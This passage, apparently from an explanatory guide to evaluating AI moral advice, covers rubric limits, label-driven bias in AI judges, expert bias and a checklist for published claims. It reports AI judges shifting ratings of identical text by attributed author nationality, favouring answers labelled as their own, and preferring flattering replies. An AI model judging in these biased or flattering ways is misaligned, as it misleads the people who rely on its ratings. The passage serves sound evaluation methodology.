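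A fixed list also gives no credit for good points that its writers missed. In 100 dilemmas, the models' rubrics contained more than twice as many unique points as the human ones, though some were general advice about how to reason. Evaluators can reduce these problems by adding two questions to the rubric: whether the recommendation follows from the reasons, and whether the reply makes an important point that isn't on the list. The answers to both depend partly on the rater's impressions, so it is best to report them separately.

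### Replacing human raters with AI

AI judges are cheap and can apply the same rubric thousands of times, but source labels can still affect their ratings. In *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, Germani and Spitale (2025) had four models write 4,800 statements on social and political topics. Each model then rated how far it agreed with every statement under ten conditions, giving 192,000 ratings. One condition named no author, and the others attributed the statement to a person, someone from a particular country or an AI model.

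Average agreement was above 90% when the statements had no author label. Attributing them to "a person from China" lowered it for all four models. The drop was largest for the Chinese model Deepseek Reasoner, at about 6 points overall and 24 points on politics and international relations. In one case, Deepseek rated a statement supporting Taiwan's independence at 85% when it was attributed to "a person" and 0% when it was attributed to "a person from China". Its written reasoning referred to the position a Chinese person would be expected to hold. The attribution changed the rating of an identical text, much as it can with human raters.

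The effect of authorship can be much smaller. In *Labels, Sources and Routes*, Satla and Nagaraj (2026) told models that an answer was either their own or another model's. Across 40 model versions, the "own" label raised the rating of the same text by an average of 0.105 points on a seven-point scale. But when asked to correct wrong answers, all 34 versions with comparable data corrected every one under both labels.

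Those mistakes may have been too easy to show a difference. On another set of reasoning questions, where models did sometimes fail to correct a mistake, accuracy under the two labels still differed by only 0.11 percentage points across 18 versions (95% interval −1.25 to 1.45). A label can therefore change a rating without changing how the judge handles an error. This may not hold for ethics, because a moral dilemma often has no provably correct answer to outweigh the label. A rating shift of 0.1 points could also decide which of two similar answers ranks higher.

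Other biases remain even when the source is hidden. Bharadwaj and colleagues found that AI judges favoured flattering replies more than people did. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubric-based judging, reports that the order of the criteria can affect AI judges' scores, and that small changes in wording can alter their verdicts on safety.

AI judges are most useful for checking specific criteria in unlabelled text. The evaluator should choose judges from model families other than the tested system's and use a majority vote, which reduced self-preference in experiments by Pombal and colleagues but didn't eliminate it. People should also check a random sample of the verdicts, even when the judges agree, because models trained on similar data can make the same mistakes.

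### Are experts less biased?

Labels might affect ethicists less, because they know more about what good moral reasoning looks like. No experiment seems to have tested this by comparing how ethicists and laypeople rate an AI's moral advice under different labels.

Evidence from other fields suggests that professional experience doesn't stop people from being biased by who they think produced something. In the study by Akpinar and colleagues, people with machine-learning expertise rated research abstracts differently depending on who they thought had written them. The Educator's *AI-generated grades less likely to be challenged by teachers* describes an experiment in which 1,300 teachers reviewed student work with a deliberately wrong grade, labelled as coming from either an AI or another teacher. They were more likely to accept an unfairly harsh grade if they thought it came from an AI.

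Recruiting enough ethicists is a major obstacle to testing them. Suppose the label effect is 0.2 standard deviations smaller for experts than for laypeople, and each person rates one text. For 80% power, the study would need about 785 people in each of four groups. Two of those groups would be experts, so it would need roughly 1,570 experts. Having each expert rate many texts would reduce that number, but the 17 experts in the pilot study by Meincke and colleagues would still be far too few. Until someone runs such a study, expert ratings need the same blinding as anyone else's.

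### A checklist for published claims

For a claim that an AI gives good moral answers:

1. What did raters judge? A high score for useful advice doesn't show that the system is virtuous.
2. What did raters believe about the source, and did the researchers assign any labels at random?
3. Whose answers did the AI's answers compete with, how did the researchers select them, and were they similar in length and style?
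4. Did the test include hard cases and bad answers, or mostly questions with obvious answers?
5. Does the margin of error allow for differences between texts as well as between raters?
6. If AI models did the judging, did they see the source, and did people check a sample of their verdicts?

For a claim that an AI is morally competent or behaves ethically, also ask:

7. Were the cases new to the model, and did it have to work out which details mattered?
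8. Did its answers change when a relevant fact changed, and stay the same when only the wording or an irrelevant fact did?
9. Did it notice when it needed more information?
10. Did the researchers test what the system does, or only what it says?
11. Did they test the version that people now use, with the same instructions and tools?
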